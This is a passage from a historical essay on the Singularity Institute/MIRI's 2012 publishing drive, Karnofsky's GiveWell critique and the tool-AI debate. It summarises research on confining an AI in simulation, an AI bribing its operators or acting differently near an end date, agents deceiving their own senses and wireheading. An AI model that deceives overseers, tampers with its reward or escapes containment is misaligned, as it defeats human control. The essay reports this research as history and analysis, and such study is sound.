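- It gives no value to anything after a fixed end date.
- Nobody looks at the results until the simulation is over.

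The AI would have nothing left to gain by the time anyone read a bribe. Hibbard called these subtle issues and did not claim to have settled them. An AI may also behave differently as the end date approaches, so designers would have to run the simulation well past the period that interested them. He thought the greatest risk was that the people operating the system would be tempted to let an AI act in the real world on their behalf.

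The proposal deals more fully with confinement than Muehlhauser and Salamon's Springer chapter does. But its usefulness depends on a model of the world, including everyone in it, that is good enough to reveal the dangers. In both papers Hibbard wrote that he was more worried about people using AI to compete with one another, in war and in business, than about unintended behaviour.

### Dewey's representation theorem

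Dewey's AGI-12 paper, "A Representation Theorem for Decisions about Causal Models", is about how an agent should work out the consequences of its choices. He wanted a formal theory partly because, like Yampolskiy and Fox, he hoped that a self-improving AI could prove that each change it made to itself was safe. If the AI relied on rules of thumb, small errors might add up and alter its goal.

He assumed that the agent has a causal model, which lists events and describes how each depends on others. In a well-known example by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the season determines whether it is raining and whether the garden sprinkler is on, and either one makes the pavement wet. It rains only in autumn and winter, and the sprinkler runs only in spring and summer. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can conclude that it is not raining, but turning the sprinkler on in January will not stop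 the rain.

To correctly predict the effect of turning on the sprinkler, the agent deletes the rule that normally controls it, sets the sprinkler to "on", and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Dewey called the altered model a submodel. Pearl had argued that agents should use submodels to predict the results of their actions, and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory also uses them for this. Dewey asked which agents must reason this way.

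He proved that an agent's preferences fit a utility function over submodels if, and only if, they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two acts.
- **Transitivity.** If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Function-independence.** It does not matter to the agent how it came to make a choice. Two acts that differ only in the process that led to the decision are equally good.
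- **Variable-independence.** Suppose that a model already fixes two events, such as "sprinkler on" and "gate shut", and that either could stand for the agent's decision. Choosing what is already fixed changes nothing in either case, so the two acts are equally good.

The first two are standard, and Dewey defended them by assuming that the agent cares only about outcomes. The others were new, and he wrote that he had tried and failed to justify them. Function-independence is open to question, since someone might prefer to give to charity freely rather than under pressure, even if the amount and everything that followed were the same.

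The proof is correct, but the theorem supports submodels less than it might seem to, because the two new conditions together imply that acts leading to the same submodel are equally good, which is most of what Dewey was trying to establish. A sceptic can still see from the theorem exactly which assumptions to reject. In October 2012 Hibbard wrote a note comparing it with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that anyone with consistent preferences between gambles acts as if maximising expected utility.

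The paper lists Dewey's affiliation as FHI and mentions SI only in the references, as the publisher of two works by Yudkowsky. SI therefore again got little visible credit for a paper it counted among its associates' publications.

### The prize and the talks

Before the conferences, SI announced a $1,000 prize for the best paper at either one on how to develop safe architectures or goals for AGI. It named the award the Turing Prize after Alan Turing, who had written that thinking machines would probably take control at some stage. Hibbard won it for "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", as both he and SI recorded at the time. Hibbard's list of his writing gives the date of the award as 11 December, the last day of the meeting.

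SI announced Hibbard as a new research associate in the same newsletter that reported the award. He had thanked Muehlhauser in both papers for helpful discussions, and SI did not say who the judges were. The prize is therefore not independent evidence that the paper was good, but it shows that SI was willing to reward someone who had criticised it for nearly a decade.

The prize is also relevant to the debate over whether SI should pay for papers with grants or prizes. For $1,000, a twentieth of what it awarded Briggs, SI rewarded a finished, peer-reviewed paper on its central problem. But Hibbard had published an article on the same subject that May and would probably have written this one without the prize.

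Carl Shulman spoke at AGI Impacts on the question "Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?" Bostrom gave one of the four invited lectures at AGI-12, on the future development of advanced AGIs and how their goal systems might behave.

SI expected a selection of papers from AGI Impacts to appear in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2013. The special issue came out in 2014, edited by the philosopher Vincent Müller. It included an article on famous predictions about AI by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of FHI, but not Shulman's paper.

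### How AGI researchers responded

The warmest response came from Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn described as Google's lead AGI developer. In the call recorded in Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn quoted Looks as telling AI developers at the first Winter Intelligence conference that "you really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says", even if it was annoying to admit that he was right. Looks, who later co-edited the AGI-11 proceedings, was qualified to judge. But Tallinn was an SI donor and had reason to pick the most favourable remark he had heard.

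Others who took the problem seriously did not accept SI's answer. Mark Waser presented "Rational Universal Benevolence: Simpler, Safer, and Wiser than 'Friendly AI'" at AGI-11. It appeared among the full papers and was ten pages long, compared with six for Yudkowsky's paper.

AGI theorists were also reaching similar conclusions without SI. The first two papers in the AGI-11 proceedings, both by Orseau and Ring, are about agents that can modify themselves or deceive their own senses. Hibbard cited them, along with Dewey's paper, as studies of how an agent might fail to do what its designers intended. This helped SI's case, because people with no stake in the institute were finding the same kind of fault in reward-seeking agents.

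The influence of SI's people is clearest in Hibbard's work. In 2012 he designed his second agent to avoid a problem like the one Dewey had described, and he adopted Muehlhauser and Helm's view that people cannot write down their own values. Yudkowsky's paper seems to have had less effect on other researchers. By 2024 its publisher had recorded 21 citations of the short version, although some people will have cited the longer one instead.

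Yudkowsky hoped to find a Friendly AI team at these conferences but had little success at first. None of SI's new research fellows in 2011 and 2012 (Muehlhauser, Shulman and Sotala) came from an AGI project, and Hibbard joined only as an unpaid associate.

Most of the people who took up the questions in Dewey's first paper were theorists, not builders of working systems. By 2015, writers on AI safety were using the phrase "value learning problem" and citing Dewey for it. Hutter himself later worked with Wyeth to extend AIXI from rewards to a wider class of utility functions, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some of an agent's hypotheses may describe its future only up to a certain point, and Wyeth and Hutter had to decide what value the agent should give to such a future. Some theorists interpret this cutoff as a chance that the agent will die.

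## The publication count and GiveWell's verdict in 2012

Muehlhauser summed up SI's chapters, articles and conference papers by saying that its fellows and associates had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming in 2012 than in all past years combined. MIRI (2012) called this the "fun fact of the day" in its progress report of 6 April. Muehlhauser repeated it in May, when he defended SI against GiveWell, and in July, in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012), which compared SI's progress with the plan.

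He supported the claim with a list of eight papers for 2012, compared with five for 2000 to 2011. Counting only staff papers, he listed four for each period. He later corrected the list to account for papers that had slipped into 2013.

| Peer-reviewed papers by | 2000–2011 | 2012, as forecast | 2012, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Research associates | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 8 |

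The last two columns have the same numbers, but only half of the papers behind them are the same.

| Paper | In the forecast | In the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, on evolution | Staff | Staff |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, Springer chapter | Staff | Moved to 2013 |
| Muehlhauser and Helm, Springer chapter | Staff | Moved to 2013 |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky, handbook chapter | Staff | Moved to 2013 (published 2014) |
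| Sotala, on digital minds | Associate | Staff |
| Sotala and Valpola, on merging minds | Associate | Staff |
| Yampolskiy and Fox, on safety engineering | Associate | Associate |
| Yampolskiy and Fox, Springer chapter | Associate | Moved to 2013 |
| Armstrong and Sotala, on predictions | Not listed | Staff |
| Dewey, AGI-12 paper | Not listed | Associate |
| Hibbard, two AGI-12 papers | Not listed | Associate |

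Four of the papers Muehlhauser listed in the spring were delayed, and four he had not listed took their place. His claim was therefore true by his own definition. Eight papers is also a large increase from the two that came out in 2011.

In July he dropped the word "forthcoming" and wrote that SI had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all past years combined. That was premature, because Yampolskiy and Fox's article came out in August and the three AGI-12 papers in December, so at most four of the eight could have been in print by then.

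### Whose papers they were

Three of the four papers that Muehlhauser credited to research fellows were by Sotala, who became a fellow only in late 2012. In the spring, Muehlhauser had listed two of those three under associates. If all three are counted as associates' papers, the associates published seven papers in 2012 and the staff published one, which Shulman wrote with Bostrom. Muehlhauser published no papers that year.

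This is a little harsh on SI. According to *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, by July Sotala was already working full-time for SI as one of nearly a dozen remote researchers it had hired, so the study of predictions was SI's work, whatever his title. Muehlhauser, Salamon and Helm had also written two chapters that Springer had not yet published, and a book's publication date is a poor measure of how much work its authors have done.

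SI contributed less to some of the other papers. Hibbard had already posted both of his, and Sotala was already preparing his two journal papers, when SI announced the two men as associates. The total for 2012 is six without Hibbard's papers and four without Sotala's as well, one fewer than in all the earlier years combined. Many institutions would still count Sotala's papers, because he had joined by the time they came out. But SI raised its count partly by recruiting people who had already written or started papers.

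### What the number leaves out

A simple count gives SI full credit for papers its people wrote with outsiders. All five of the earlier papers had a single author, but four of the eight in 2012 had a coauthor from outside SI. If each author gets an equal share of the credit, SI's people wrote the equivalent of six papers in 2012, up from five before. The research fellows wrote the equivalent of two and a half, down from four.

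The comparison also depends on which older papers count. Muehlhauser left out four that SI's people had presented at meetings on computing and philosophy in 2009, but he included one from the Beyond AI conference in 2012. Adding the four would raise the earlier total to nine and make the claim false. He may have had a good reason to exclude them, since it is unclear how carefully anyone had reviewed them.

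The venues were respectable but mostly specialised. Four of the eight papers came from two small AI conferences, and three from journals about consciousness. None appeared in a journal with the standing of *Noûs* or *The Philosophical Review*, where SI had hoped Briggs would publish. Peer review did not guarantee quality either, as the error in Armstrong and Sotala's paper shows.

On the other hand, the count leaves out some of SI's most technical work, including the halting-oracle post and the mathematics workshop of November 2012. SI reported that the workshop participants thought their result would be worth one to three papers if they published it.

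The count is therefore good evidence that people connected with SI were publishing more, but weak evidence that SI's staff were. It also does not measure the quality of the work. Karnofsky cared most about quality and had been asking about it since February 2011.

### Karnofsky's critique

On 11 May 2012, five weeks after the "fun fact", Karnofsky published a long critique of SI on LessWrong. GiveWell had previously confined itself to areas such as international aid, but a new project, GiveWell Labs, allowed it to consider any charity. Karnofsky said GiveWell did not plan to recommend SI. His colleagues agreed, though the arguments were his own. He also thought that, given SI's finances at the time, withholding money from SI would probably help its mission more than donating. He did not reject the cause, and planned to look further into ways of reducing the risk of human extinction.

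Several of his complaints concerned the steps SI had taken since 2011.

Karnofsky thought SI published little for the number of people it had. Its core staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on AI or the theory of Friendly AI. He had read in the strategic plan that Yudkowsky was busy writing books for the general public.

He welcomed the strategic plan and the monthly reports as steps towards transparency. But he found no clear measure by which SI had agreed to be judged. The goals he found were either basic tasks, such as designing a website, or vague ones, such as "publish more papers".

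Karnofsky thought SI would have more impressive supporters if it argued its enormous claims well. People had pointed him to Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement from either endorsing SI's specific views, and he suspected from their talks at the Summit that they disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions.

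Karnofsky thought SI had passed up chances to test its abilities. He again suggested that it develop harmless inventions, preferably ones that would sell. He thought such tests mattered more because SI's people seemed to believe they were unusually rational. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which do not show that the writer can play.

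He connected this belief to SI's trouble in persuading people. He thought that when SI failed to convince others, it too often decided they were not rational enough to follow its arguments, instead of re-examining those arguments. He also feared that SI chose its staff, and the critics it listened to, from people who already shared its assumptions.

Karnofsky also praised SI's people, who he believed sincerely wanted to help the world and cared more about being right than about being conventional or polite. He had a generally good impression of the new leadership, and saw Muehlhauser, the executive director, and Helm, the development director, as a step forward in transparency and in testing their own rationality. He would not be surprised if SI improved, but its leaders were so new that he preferred to judge SI by its record.

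### Why the overview chapter did not help

Karnofsky's most serious complaint was that SI's arguments were weak. He had read a very large share of what SI had published and found no clear answer to any of his three main objections. His objection about "tool" AI shows why the recent papers had not changed his mind.

A tool, in Karnofsky's sense, calculates which action would score best and shows the answer to a person, as Google Maps does with routes. An agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could run as a tool, that an AGI probably could too, and that a tool AGI would be much safer than an agent, even one with the best-designed goals. SI seemed to assume that any AGI would be an agent.

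People had recommended Muehlhauser and Salamon's Springer chapter to him as the clearest and most recent account of SI's basic position. On this question, he found only a remark, citing a paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, that an AI built just to answer questions would have dangers of its own. He looked up that paper, which described a question-answering AI as an agent in a box, with a drive of its own. He also looked up Omohundro's 2008 paper on the goals that AIs are likely to have, which defined an AI as a system with goals. Each work assumed what he wanted someone to argue for.

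This is the best evidence of how much SI gained by adopting academic form. Muehlhauser and Salamon had written the chapter for careful outsiders like Karnofsky. The argument was still missing a step, but he could now see exactly where, which had been harder with Yudkowsky's essays.

### The concession, and an argument about the past

Muehlhauser read a draft of the critique, and Karnofsky printed his reaction at the top of the published version. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about SI's past competence, or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put the point about tool AI in the second group. Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's response strongly in SI's favour because it made him think SI was more likely to fix the problems.

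One LessWrong commenter was less impressed, and asked why SI was so sure that its reasoning was good but badly presented, when the reasoning itself might be bad. Muehlhauser's plan to write things up more clearly was still sensible, since it would help show whether the reasoning or the presentation was at fault, but SI would have to be willing to find that Karnofsky was right.

In the comments, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011, beginning with the publication count. He added that he had a dozen more papers in development. He directed the research and would write the final drafts, but remote researchers did most of the work, and he put in only 5% to 20% of the hours. A reader objected that people usually get this sort of support after they have made a discovery. The reader later explained that the papers had seemed thin because they argued for things that seemed obvious,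 such as the likelihood of human-level AI before 2100, and that they might be more useful as outreach.

Muehlhauser himself said that his papers barely counted as original research, because they mostly summarised and clarified other people's ideas. SI would need someone else to develop new ideas about decision theory and Friendly AI. It kept trying to hire such people, but they kept refusing, including two in the previous three weeks. This is more revealing than the publication count, because SI had found a way to produce more papers without finding the people to do the research it thought most important.

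The same discussion also covered why SI had been so badly run before. Yudkowsky wrote that SI could not have afforded the recent improvements in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that most of the improvements were cheap and that what SI had lacked was "general rationality".

Yudkowsky replied that Muehlhauser had misunderstood him. He had known he could not run an organisation and had hoped others would do it while he worked on Friendly AI and wrote his essays, but they had not succeeded. Money mattered because it had kept SI going long enough to take risks, such as paying Muehlhauser to stay on before anyone knew he would become director. One reader thought it would be more accurate to thank the donors for funding SI until it stumbled on some competent employees. After a conversation with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser wrote that several apparent blunders now looked to him like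 reasonable decisions, or at least mistakes that were hard to foresee.

Yudkowsky's account is plausible, but it does not explain the shortage of papers. A commenter familiar with the old visiting fellows programme recalled that SI had scored its fellows partly on writing conference papers and had given them no points for improving the organisation. If so, SI had wanted papers for years yet had published few that passed review. Poor management may have contributed, since someone has to make sure drafts are finished and submitted.

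### Muehlhauser's reply in July

Muehlhauser answered the critique point by point in July, in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. He agreed that SI's arguments were often vague, and quoted a writer who had tried to summarise Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson but could not work out Yudkowsky's side. He blamed a shortage of money and of people who could do the work and would accept a charity's pay.

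He gave one example of what SI had not had time to write. With Shulman, Paul Christiano and Nick Beckstead, he had outlined a paper that made the case for working on AI risk in four steps:

1. Machines will eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and modify them so easily.
2. They will not necessarily do what people want.
3. Research now could make a good outcome more likely.
4. Few people are doing this research, and it may take a long time, so it should start soon.

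This argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser pointed out that if the hardware for AGI arrives before the software, the world could go from one AGI to billions as fast as people can copy a program. The argument was a better answer to sceptics than the Springer chapter because it relied on fewer disputed forecasts. But in July 2012 it existed only as an outline and a few paragraphs in a blog post.

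He admitted that Karnofsky was generally right about endorsements and that SI had not tried very hard to get any. He thought it more impressive that the leading AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, discussed Friendly AI and mentioned Yudkowsky and Omohundro. He rejected commercial products as a distraction from SI's mission, though they might suit CFAR. He also conceded that SI could not match FHI's publication rate or the credibility FHI had as part of a university.

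He explained SI's activities by saying that it had needed to build a movement first. Until recently, he said, SI had neither the money nor enough interested people to start forming a Friendly AI team. This is a reasonable defence of the Summit and LessWrong, but in making it he also conceded that SI had done little of the research it existed to do.

Six days later, in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, he confirmed some of what Karnofsky had said about goals. The plan had set no dates, so he relied on his memory of hoping to finish most of it by the end of 2012. He judged that SI had done "exceptionally well" at explaining itself to academics, though he counted two blog posts replying to Karnofsky as well as the papers. He had never expected SI to be solving open problems in Friendly AI theory by the end of the year, although that was part of the plan's first strategy. Overall he thought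 SI was a bit behind, mainly because it had put so much effort into CFAR. He promised that Yudkowsky's series on open problems would begin in late August, and in late September a reader asked whether Yudkowsky was still working on it.

### Yudkowsky on tool AI

Yudkowsky answered the tool objection himself in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He argued that a tool would have dangers too, because an AGI has to choose how to explain its plans, and what it tells people affects what they do. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AGI replies that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Someone would have to define mathematically what counts as an honest and useful explanation, which he said would take the same skills as building a Friendly AI.

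Yudkowsky also explained why SI had not discussed tool AI before. Many people thought they had an obvious solution to the problem of AI, he said, and nearly all of their solutions were different. For example, Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, and Schmidhuber wanted AIs that valued a certain kind of complexity. The leading textbook discussed the problem for three and a half pages without mentioning tool AI. He thought it unfair to call SI negligent for not having addressed the solution Karnofsky favoured.

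This is a fair answer to the charge of negligence but a weaker defence of the Springer chapter. The chapter's whole account of the danger depended on the assumption that an AGI must have goals, and readers could question that assumption without thinking of tools.

### Karnofsky's response

Karnofsky thanked both men but was not persuaded. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, he said that SI might have any of three missions: to build a Friendly AI itself, to work out a theory that others could use, or to reduce the risks of AGI in any way it could. Several of the replies worked only if SI had the third mission, to which almost any activity might be relevant. But he argued that a broad mission gives donors less output to judge an organisation by than a narrow one does, so they need more reason to think the team is exceptional.

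Karnofsky found the main evidence that SI's staff were exceptional in three things Muehlhauser had mentioned: Yudkowsky's essays, his Harry Potter novel about rational thinking, and the Summit. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough, and none of them was a research paper. Muehlhauser had cited SI's papers to explain its views, not to prove that its staff were exceptional, and Karnofsky did not treat them as proof either.

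They also disagreed about what to compare SI with. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky seemed to think it was enough that AI was an overwhelmingly important risk and that SI was among the best organisations working on it. Karnofsky wanted to compare SI with every charity that asks for donations. Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, asked Karnofsky what achievements would be good enough for the broad mission, and Muehlhauser wanted to know too. The question was fair, since Karnofsky had criticised SI for having no clear measure of success but had not given one himself.

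Karnofsky replied under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that the burden of mathematical precision lay with SI. He sketched a tool version of AIXI that would compute the best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about it, but not carry it out. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can only pursue goals about what it observes, such as its reward signal, and that nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world, even in a very simple toy universe. He planned to discuss this in his series on open problems.

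This exchange in blog comments was more precise than anything in the Springer chapter on the same question. It supports Muehlhauser's view that such discussion moves faster outside journals. It also shows what a useful paper might have contained.

### Which complaints papers could answer

The Institute could answer the complaint about low output directly by publishing more papers. By the end of 2012 it had not yet done so if output was measured per person, since the researchers who had been on staff all year had published only Shulman's paper with Bostrom.

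Papers could also supply the missing arguments, but only if they were about the right subjects. None of the eight papers of 2012 replied to Karnofsky. Hibbard's papers came closest, since they described an agent that only learns and reports. A paper on whether an AGI could remain a tool would have helped SI's case with him more than several on digital minds. One LessWrong commenter suggested that SI try to prove a theorem that a sufficiently advanced tool cannot be told apart from an agent, and submit the proof to mathematicians and computer scientists. Yudkowsky said he did not believe the claim in that form. The suggestion was still good, because experts could have checked a proof of some weaker claim without trusting SI.

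Endorsements and tests are harder cases. A strong paper might win over a well-known scientist, but SI would still have to ask for a public endorsement. Peer review is a test of sorts, but Karnofsky wanted a much tougher one.

Publishing more papers could not fix SI's vague goals. For that, SI needed to set specific targets in advance. If it had announced in August 2011 that its staff would publish four papers in 2012 on named subjects, anyone could have checked whether it succeeded. Muehlhauser compared SI's output with past years only when most of the papers were already on the way. Papers also could not address the 2009 theft, which had cost SI more than a fifth of that year's budget. SI needed the better financial controls that Muehlhauser described in July, and the court judgments ordering two former employees to repay the money.

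Finally, some of Karnofsky's objections were to the strategy itself. He thought there was a greater than 90% chance that SI's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. He also thought the chance of disaster would be over 90% even if SI had a proof that its AI was Friendly and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked it, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. A longer list of theoretical papers could not have met that objection in 2012, though he later changed his mind about much of this.

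## The institute's standing after 2012

In December 2012 Muehlhauser announced that the Singularity Institute (SI) had done enough to build a movement and would now concentrate on research. That month's newsletter summed up the previous twelve years as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Muehlhauser thought SI now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford to hire them. He also mentioned more than 30 research papers to show that SI had not neglected research until then. By his own count, only 13 of SI's papers had passed peer review by the end of 2012, so most of the 30 were working papers or something similar.

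The institute soon had little left to do except research. It had sold the Summit, and the terms of the sale required it to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University. CFAR had taken over the rationality training. In April 2013 MIRI also decided to put less effort into public outreach. FHI and a new centre at Cambridge University, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), were doing more of it, and they had prestige that MIRI could not match.

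### Why MIRI turned to mathematics

MIRI did not plan to write many more papers like those of 2011 and 2012. It thought its explanatory papers had been useful, but doubted that more would add much once Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey and a forthcoming book by Bostrom were out. It still valued research on strategy (how AI is likely to develop and what people can do about it now). But few people could do it well, and academics seldom took it up, because it was speculative, crossed several disciplines and relied on assumptions many of them did not share.

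Mathematics avoided this difficulty because a mathematician can find a clearly stated problem interesting without believing that it matters for AI. As evidence, MIRI noted that Timothy Gowers, who had started the Polymath Project, and several other professional mathematicians commented on a draft of one of its results within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog. A few comments are slight evidence of academic interest, but these came faster than a journal would have responded.

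Muehlhauser gave further reasons in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the edited transcript of a meeting in October 2013. (Open Philanthropy is the grantmaking organisation that grew out of GiveWell Labs.) He expected to learn some things about strategy only by trying to design safe systems. He also thought technical problems attracted cleverer people, who might then start thinking about strategy too.

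The change of direction partly reflected a judgement on the 2011 plan. SI had hoped that papers for academics would improve its credibility, but less than two years later, as MIRI, it sought academic interest in a different kind of work.

In early 2014, Muehlhauser reviewed MIRI's strategy and explanation research in *2013 in Review* (2014) and admitted that he had no numerical measure of what it had achieved. He did not have "a good sense" of how useful the year's work had been to other researchers, though he expected such effects to take several years. That work included the four Springer chapters delayed from 2012. One of them, Yudkowsky's "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", was only a shortened version of a chapter he had published in 2008.

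MIRI could count visits to its web pages but not downloads of its papers. Its most popular page of 2013 was a blog post, "When Will AI Be Created?", with about 15,500 views. Each interview with an expert took a few hours of staff time, while a long analytical post could take 60 hours, and Muehlhauser decided interviews were the more efficient way to meet some of his goals. Experienced professors were "not yet knocking down our door" to ask what they could write about, but many graduate students were asking.

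He had also partly changed his mind about explanatory writing. He now thought it usually gave more value for the effort than new research on strategy, because MIRI and FHI had an unusually large backlog of finished thinking that nobody had explained clearly. He had said much the same in December 2011, when he estimated that 30 to 40 papers were waiting to be written, and two years of papers had evidently not cleared the backlog.

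His review of the technical work was less favorable to the earlier years. He listed everything the institute had made public on Friendly AI research from 2000 to 2012 in that section of MIRI's *2013 in Review*. The list includes a few non-technical works such as *Creating Friendly AI*, some philosophical writing on timeless decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers by Peter de Blanc and Daniel Dewey. It includes none of the eight peer-reviewed papers of 2012, although in April 2013 MIRI had counted Dewey's AGI-12 paper as Friendly AI mathematics.

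Muehlhauser felt that MIRI had produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all the earlier years together. Like his claim about publications in 2012, this comparison is weak because the earlier total was so small. He added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before 2013 than MIRI and its workshops made that year, but had not published most of it, which left outsiders unable to check the claim.

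He also reported that the best researchers he spoke to complained most that MIRI's work was too informal, or too unclear to understand without more effort than they were willing to make. Muehlhauser had made a similar complaint about *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in March 2011, before he had any connection with the institute.

### Citations and Bostrom's book

Philosophers found the paper that SI had most wanted outsiders to read. PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for Muehlhauser and Salamon's Springer chapter lists seven works. Two are by people connected with SI or FHI: a 2017 article by Sotala and the arms-race paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The other five include a 2024 *Philosophy Compass* survey of arguments for catastrophic risk and a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that AGI is mathematically impossible.

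The same index lists 15 citations for the arms-race paper, about twice as many, although it was published in a journal three years after the Springer book came out. The index mainly covers philosophy, so the full totals are probably higher for both. The arms-race paper's two Oxford coauthors may have helped, but it also had a simple model that others could use, and its subject became more topical as companies began to compete over AI.

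Other figures are harder to interpret. Rankless' *Kaj Sotala*, a profile based on the OpenAlex database, lists 154 citations for nine of Sotala's papers, or about 17 each. The nine include work with Armstrong and with Yampolskiy, so the average is weak evidence of how often the two journal papers of 2012 were cited. Yudkowsky's short AGI-11 paper, which he wrote alone, had 21 citations by 2024. These numbers are respectable for specialised papers, but they do not suggest that SI's publications changed any academic field.

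Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had a much greater effect. The book examines how machines might surpass people and how people might keep control of them. MIRI's staff gave more than 100 hours of feedback on its drafts. Bostrom also drew on several papers that SI had counted as its own or its associates' work. He used the estimate of the computing power needed to repeat evolution, the model of an arms race, and Dewey's formula for an agent that learns what to value.

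SI's research reached a large academic audience through Bostrom's book. Bostrom had coauthored the papers on evolution and arms races, and Dewey had moved to FHI by 2012, so it was natural for readers to credit Oxford. The philosopher John Danaher, who cited Muehlhauser and Salamon, wrote in *Minds and Machines* in 2015 that Bostrom's book was the high point of the growing academic literature on AI risk. SI's people seem to have expected this. In 2013 Yudkowsky recommended Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter as a compact overview for readers waiting for the book.

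Some of SI's academic connections also predated the effort to publish. In January 2013 MIRI thanked Michael Vassar, its former president, for building relationships with the philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the physicist Max Tegmark. Vassar had made these contacts by talking to people, mostly before SI had published much. Chalmers had introduced mainstream philosophers to the singularity in two papers. Tegmark later co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised an influential conference on AI safety in early 2015.

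### Donations from 2011 to 2013

Donors gave more each year. The summer drive brought in $250,000 in 2011, more than $300,000 in 2012 and, according to MIRI, $400,000 in 2013, a record at the time. The fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) gives a fuller account of the twelve months from March 2013:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, in the cryptocurrency XRP | $525,000 |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 |
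| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 |
| Other individuals, with matching gifts from employers | $690,000 |
| Gifts in kind | $89,000 |
| Credit card and similar schemes | $5,000 |
| Grants | $0 |

Muehlhauser said donations grew by about 75% from 2012 to 2013. Donations in 2013, excluding gifts in kind, totaled $1.57 million, which implies roughly $900,000 in 2012. But a third of the 2013 money came from McCaleb, and without his gift the growth would have been about 16%. SI's 2011 plan had made its more ambitious projects depend on a lasting increase of $500,000, which one large gift in a volatile currency did not provide.

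The comparison also understates MIRI's progress. Some of the 2012 donations were for rationality training, and by 2013 donors who preferred that work had switched to CFAR, as SI had intended. MIRI replaced their donations and raised more, for a narrower purpose.

Papers do not seem to have brought in many of these donors. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first found it, and about 35 people answered. Twenty-one had found it through Yudkowsky's blog posts and four through his Harry Potter novel, so at most about ten could have started with a paper. Nearly all said they gave because the mission was important, and about half also mentioned the new technical research and its results.

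MIRI had hoped to reach new kinds of people, but Muehlhauser reported that it was still very difficult to attract donors who had not already spent time in communities concerned with rationality, effective charity or AI risk. A paper could still have reassured someone who had found the institute through a blog post.

### AI researchers in 2013 and 2014

In October 2013, after MIRI had finished most of the papers in its publishing drive, Karnofsky brought two sympathetic researchers to meet Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. They were Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science. Karnofsky began by saying that he often talked to Amodei and Steinhardt about how bad some of MIRI's strategies seemed, although he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

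Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He also disagreed that designers had to build in safety from the beginning, since enough technical research might let them add it later. MIRI's summary of the meeting (2014) lists many more disagreements. Yudkowsky repeated his AGI-11 example of an AI that fills the universe with smiling faces, but Amodei and Steinhardt found that whole class of failures implausible. They also thought people could probably build an AI that only answered questions, but Yudkowsky thought this would be very hard.

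In 2011 Amodei had told Karnofsky and Tallinn that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI might be too vague to apply to any real system. By 2013 he was disputing particular ways a system might fail. This was a more useful argument, but it took place in conversation, and he was no closer to agreeing with SI.

The two sides also disagreed about how to interest other academics. Amodei and Steinhardt thought it was enough to describe a problem in plain English, because academics are trained to turn such descriptions into formal questions. Yudkowsky believed MIRI would have to solve 50% or 80% of a problem before handing it over. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was fairly easy to get people to do useful safety work, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. The response to *Superintelligence* a year later suggests that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic, since Bostrom interested many researchers with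 a book written mostly in plain English.

Steinhardt returned to the subject in January 2014, in a conversation with Muehlhauser that MIRI (2014) summarized. He thought that MIRI's culture and way of communicating kept other researchers away more than the number of steps in its arguments did. He would have started with the harm that badly engineered systems cause, and pointed out that people were coming to rely on increasingly autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along these lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people were not excited about presenting the problem that way. The paper might have suited AI researchers better than the Springer chapters did, because they could have accepted its starting point without believing in an intelligence explosion.

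Theorists continued to be more receptive. In *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*, Everitt and Hutter proposed an agent that treats its reward as evidence about what it should value, so it has no reason to tamper with the reward. This is close to Dewey's 2011 idea, which LessWrong's *Value Learning* still names as the origin of the approach. Dewey's paper has probably had the clearest influence on later technical work of any in SI's publishing drive. He wrote it as an unpaid associate and released a draft four months before SI released its plan.

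### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

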